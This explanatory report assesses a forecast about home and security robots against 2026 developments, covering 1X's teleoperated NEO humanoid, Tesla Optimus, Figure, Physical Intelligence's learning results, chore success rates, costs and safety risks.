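Knightscope's revenue gives a rough idea of how few security robots are in use. The company earned about $10.8 million in 2024, some of it from emergency telephones. A robot leased at $9 an hour all year would bring in about $79,000, so even if all the revenue had come from leases at that price, it would account for only about 137 robots. Actual prices vary between contracts, but the fleet is clearly tiny compared with the number of human guards or security cameras.

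Amazon's Astro was no more successful at patrolling small businesses. A fixed camera can watch a doorway all day for much less money, and a guard can walk upstairs to investigate a noise. So patrol robots suit only a few kinds of places, such as large, flat car parks that would need many cameras.

Drones may be stronger evidence for this part of the forecast. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending them to emergency calls in 2018, and other American police departments have since done the same. A drone can often reach the scene before a patrol car and show officers what is happening. The panel's phrase "enhance security" is vague enough to include these drones, although they respond to incidents across a city rather than guard a particular building.

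## Humanoids and other home robots with arms

Unlike a robot vacuum, which works best when it touches only the floor, a robot that loads a dishwasher has to grip a wet glass firmly enough not to drop it and gently enough not to break it, then fit it into a half-full rack. The AI100 panel expected research on this kind of manipulation to become applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025", but expected commercial uses to stay narrow.

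NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X, is a good test of both claims because 1X designed it for homes and takes orders at a published price.

### What 1X promised

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced the NEO robot in *NEO Home Robot* on 28 October 2025. It weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and has a soft body in a knitted suit. Motors move its limbs by pulling on tendons, and each hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall and runs for four hours on a charge.

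Early buyers pay $20,000, which includes priority delivery in 2026. Customers can also subscribe for $499 a month, with a six-month minimum and later delivery. 1X reported in *NEO Factory* (2026) that customers had booked its first year of production, 10,000 robots, within five days. But a booking requires only a refundable $200 deposit. If every customer paid just that, 1X collected about $2 million towards robots worth $200 million, so the bookings are better evidence of curiosity than of how many people will pay.

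Deliveries have been slow. According to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025), 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, planned in June 2025 to have 100 NEOs in homes by the end of that year. In April 2026 the company was prioritizing its own staff, who were testing the robots at home, and told customers that some would get theirs in 2026 and others later. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first American homes to receive one at the end of the year.

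The number of customers with a NEO at home in December 2026 is unknown. It was probably tiny or zero as late as 3 November, when *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming". The article reported that 1X employees had found a use for defective NEO heads, which can sit on a shelf and operate the television.

### What NEO does alone

1X promised that from the first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. 1X also advertised that NEO could fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy, but its order page gives laundry as the example of a job for "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which an employee helps remotely. The company had not specified which jobs NEO would do entirely alone at launch, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

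Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* visited 1X around the launch and saw NEO do nothing autonomously, according to kompas.wasmer.app's *Considering buying a 20k home robot*. The company showed her a video of the robot opening a door by itself. Børnich told her that NEO would do most things autonomously in 2026, though the quality might lag at first. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described it as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

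Stern's visit also showed a problem that better AI alone cannot fix. NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it. The operator already understood dishes and dishwashers, so the delay must have come from the robot's hands, the controls or the operator's limited view and sense of touch.

### When an operator can see into the home

The owner schedules the sessions. An operator then wears a Quest 3 headset to see through NEO's cameras and move its arms, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners can mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people in the video. 1X says an operator cannot take control without the owner's approval.

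These controls limit live viewing, but recordings are a separate problem. 1X wants data from homes to train its models, and Børnich told Stern that early buyers had to accept this. Owners can opt out of some collection and sharing, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A NEO that carries laundry into a bedroom will see more than a vacuum does from floor level. The Roomba J7 leak showed that pictures can spread widely once a supplier has them.

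1X calls teleoperation a temporary measure. A commentator in The Robot Report proposed making it the product, with remote workers using the robots to clean homes, hotels and care facilities. That could be a useful service, but it would not refute the panel's claim about narrow uses.

### Tesla, Figure and Sunday

Three other American companies have made prominent promises about general-purpose robots. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid for factories and later homes. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and techyes.pages.dev's *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* record the targets that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, set for the robot. Figure makes the humanoid Figure 03, whose initial release was not ready for home use, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. Sunday Robotics is developing Memo, which has two arms on a wheeled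 base.

| Company and date of claim | Promise | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, early 2025 | 5,000 Optimus robots built in 2025 | Tesla very probably missed the target |
| Tesla, October 2025 | A production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of the line was in place and production had begun, but full speed was at least a year away |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Sales to the public in 2027 | Musk expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 |
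| Figure, February 2025 | First tests in homes during 2025 | Figure 03 appeared in October 2025, but not yet as a product for homes; no home sales confirmed |
| Sunday, November 2025 | A trial of Memo in 50 homes from late 2026 | Start of the trial not confirmed |

Tesla has made progress on Optimus, but it is hard to measure because the company gave no production, order or revenue figures for the robot in its October 2026 results (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Musk blamed the delay in deliveries on the robot's hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). On 3 December he told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*).

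Humanoids outside the home are also scarce. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand were doing work. Most of the others were for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Even if all 20,000 had gone to households and done several chores unaided, they would equal less than 2% of the Roomba's early sales rate of a little over a million a year. 1X's target of 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 would still be less than a tenth of that rate. Tesla's line could match the Roomba's rate, but only if it ran at nearly full speed and households bought most of the robots.

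### How the robots learn

Programmers cannot write rules for every way a shirt might land on a bed, so most of these companies train their robots on examples:

1. A person controls the robot through a chore, often with a headset and hand controllers. The robot records its camera images, the positions of its joints and the person's commands.
2. Engineers label each recording with an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
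3. They train a vision-language-action model to predict the person's next movements from the images and the instruction. The model usually starts as a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can recognise a cup before it sees any robot data.
4. At work, the model produces a short burst of movements. The robot carries them out, takes new images and repeats the process until the job is finished.

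A well-known weakness of copying people in this way is that small errors build up. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the robot may end up in a position that no demonstrator reached, and its next prediction is then likely to be worse. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that in the worst case the expected total error grows with the square of the task's length, so a chore ten times as long can produce a hundred times as much error. One remedy is for a person to take over when the robot starts to go wrong and add the correction to the training data.

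1X's Redwood model learns from teleoperated tasks, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. The company has since added a second method, the 1X World Model, which generates a video of what the robot should see as it does the job, then works out which movements would produce that video. This lets 1X draw on ordinary videos of people, which are far more plentiful than robot recordings. 1X announced that NEO could now generate and carry out actions in "countless scenarios", but a robot can attempt many chores and still fail at most of them.

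### Whether data from many homes helps

The panel expected cloud learning to improve home robots. The best evidence that varied home data helps comes from Physical Intelligence, a California company that develops AI models for other makers' robots. For its π0.5 model, published in April 2025, researchers collected about 400 hours of data from two-armed wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes and combined it with a much larger amount from other robots and the web. The robots did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training homes rose. With about 100 training homes, they did nearly as well as robots whose training data included the test home.

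So the training part of the panel's idea works. The full idea, in which customers' robots supply the data and then improve, requires customers to have robots at home first. 1X designed its operator sessions to collect this data, but in 2026 its home data came mainly from its own staff. Sunday avoids the problem by sending people gloves that record their hand movements as they do chores.

Tesla has collected driving data from its huge fleet of cars, but Musk acknowledged that it has no such fleet of robots (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). Tesla therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks repeatedly. This would produce plenty of data, but the robots would meet fewer unexpected situations there than in thousands of family kitchens.

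### How often robots succeed at chores

The 2026 AI Index, Stanford's annual collection of AI statistics, put robots' success rate at 12% on household tasks and 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of robot arms. The 12% almost certainly comes from a simulation too, so the difference between the figures probably doesn't show how much worse robots do in real homes. It matches the winning result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which software controlled a virtual two-armed robot through 50 household activities. The winners fully completed about 12% of their attempts and scored 26% when partial progress counted.

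The gap between 12% and 89.4% therefore has more to do with the tasks. In RLBench a fixed arm does short jobs such as opening a drawer. BEHAVIOR's activities take several minutes and require the robot to move between rooms, find objects and handle them in a sensible order. Neither figure measures how often a physical robot succeeds in a home.

Tests with physical robots are more encouraging, though the companies ran them themselves. In the π0.5 experiments, robots put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. They also made mistakes, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer while putting things away, and could not manage unfamiliar handles. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a newer model, π*0.6, had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In January 2026 Figure showed a humanoid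 unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The job took four minutes and involved 61 actions by the company's count, but Figure had chosen the kitchen.

The Physical Intelligence results satisfy the weakest reading of the panel's claim about robot arms, that a robot with arms could do useful chores unaided in a home its developers had not prepared. They also fit the panel's date surprisingly well. But a household could not buy these robots as a finished product, and a two-hour run of folding doesn't show how well a robot would work over a year in a family's home.

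### Why 95% reliability is not enough

Long chores are hard partly because a robot has to get so many steps right. If every step has the same chance of success, failures are independent and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is the success rate multiplied by itself once for each step:

- **Ten steps at 95% each:** 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, or about 60%.
- **Ten steps at 99% each:** 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, or about 90%.

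A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish a 61-step chore, like Figure's dishwasher job, 4% of the time. At 99%, it would finish 54% of the time. To finish 19 times out of 20, it would need to succeed at about 99.92% of the steps.

In real chores, a robot that misses a cup can try again, but one mistake can also cause others. A badly placed plate, for example, can block every plate after it. Noticing and repairing mistakes may therefore matter more than a small improvement in the success rate of each step, though some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be repaired.

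### What the subscription buys

At $499 a month, subscription payments would total NEO's $20,000 purchase price after about 40 months. Renting is safer for anyone who doubts that NEO will be useful for that long, since the minimum commitment is $2,994.

The more important comparison is with a human cleaner. Median pay for maids and housekeeping cleaners was about $17 an hour in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that wage, the $499 monthly fee would cover about 29 hours of work. Households usually pay more than the wage, because an agency also covers travel, insurance and its own costs. At twice the wage, the fee would still buy nearly 15 hours a month, or more than three hours a week.

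A cleaner can do bathrooms, stairs and beds in those hours without a remote helper. But NEO is there every day and could do small jobs at any time, so it might be worth the money even if it worked slowly. It would have to do them reliably, though, and the time the owner spends supervising it also counts against it.

1X can't rely on operators for long. If it paid them $17 an hour, one hour of teleoperation a day would use up the whole subscription fee, leaving nothing for the robot, repairs or software. Cheaper labour abroad would lower the cost, but a low-priced subscription still makes sense only if the robot soon does most of the work alone.

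### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

Brooks made the best-known case against the current approach in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay. He criticised companies including Tesla and Figure, which hoped to teach robots from videos of people doing tasks. He argued that video leaves out much of what makes hands skilful. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people constantly adjust their grip in response to pressure, vibration and slipping. In one experiment he described, a person who could easily pick up and strike a match fumbled badly after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, although she could still see everything.

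Brooks also rejected the idea that enough data will solve the problem, as it seemed to do for speech and images. Engineers in those fields had spent decades learning how to capture and encode the right signals before neural networks took over, and there is no equivalent tradition for touch. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest here, but that doesn't weaken the evidence about hands.

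The builders have replied mostly with hardware. 1X builds touch sensing into NEO's fingers and palms, and Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands that can also control their force. Figure says Figure 03's fingertips can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. Tesla has broadened its training to combine video with demonstrations and the robots' own practice. The companies are partly conceding Brooks's point, because they would hardly add touch sensors and robot practice if ordinary video were enough.

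The laundry results are the strongest evidence against Brooks's argument. Physical Intelligence's robots fold clothes with simple two-fingered grippers, guided by cameras and the positions of their joints, without human-like touch. Teleoperators also complete many chores mainly by sight. So Brooks is probably wrong if "dexterity" includes every useful household task. But a robot can squeeze cloth too hard without damaging it. Small fasteners, slippery glasses and objects at the back of a cupboard are better tests of his argument, and Tesla's continuing trouble with robot hands suggests that such tasks remain difficult.

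### The danger of a falling humanoid

Brooks also objects to legs. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and if it fails, it falls on whatever is beside it. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much. He advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and most kitchens are too small for that.

1X made NEO light and soft to reduce the risk of injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the design also avoids gaps that could pinch fingers. At 30 kg, NEO would hit the ground with about half the energy of a 60 kg humanoid falling from the same height. That is a large improvement, but a 30 kg robot is still heavy enough to injure a toddler, and a soft covering would not prevent burns if the robot dropped a pan of hot water.

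A robot's arms can be dangerous even when it doesn't fall. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it fired him for poor performance.

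Sunday avoids much of the risk of falling by putting Memo on wheels, which keep it upright if the power fails. But like many earlier home robots, Memo can't climb stairs.
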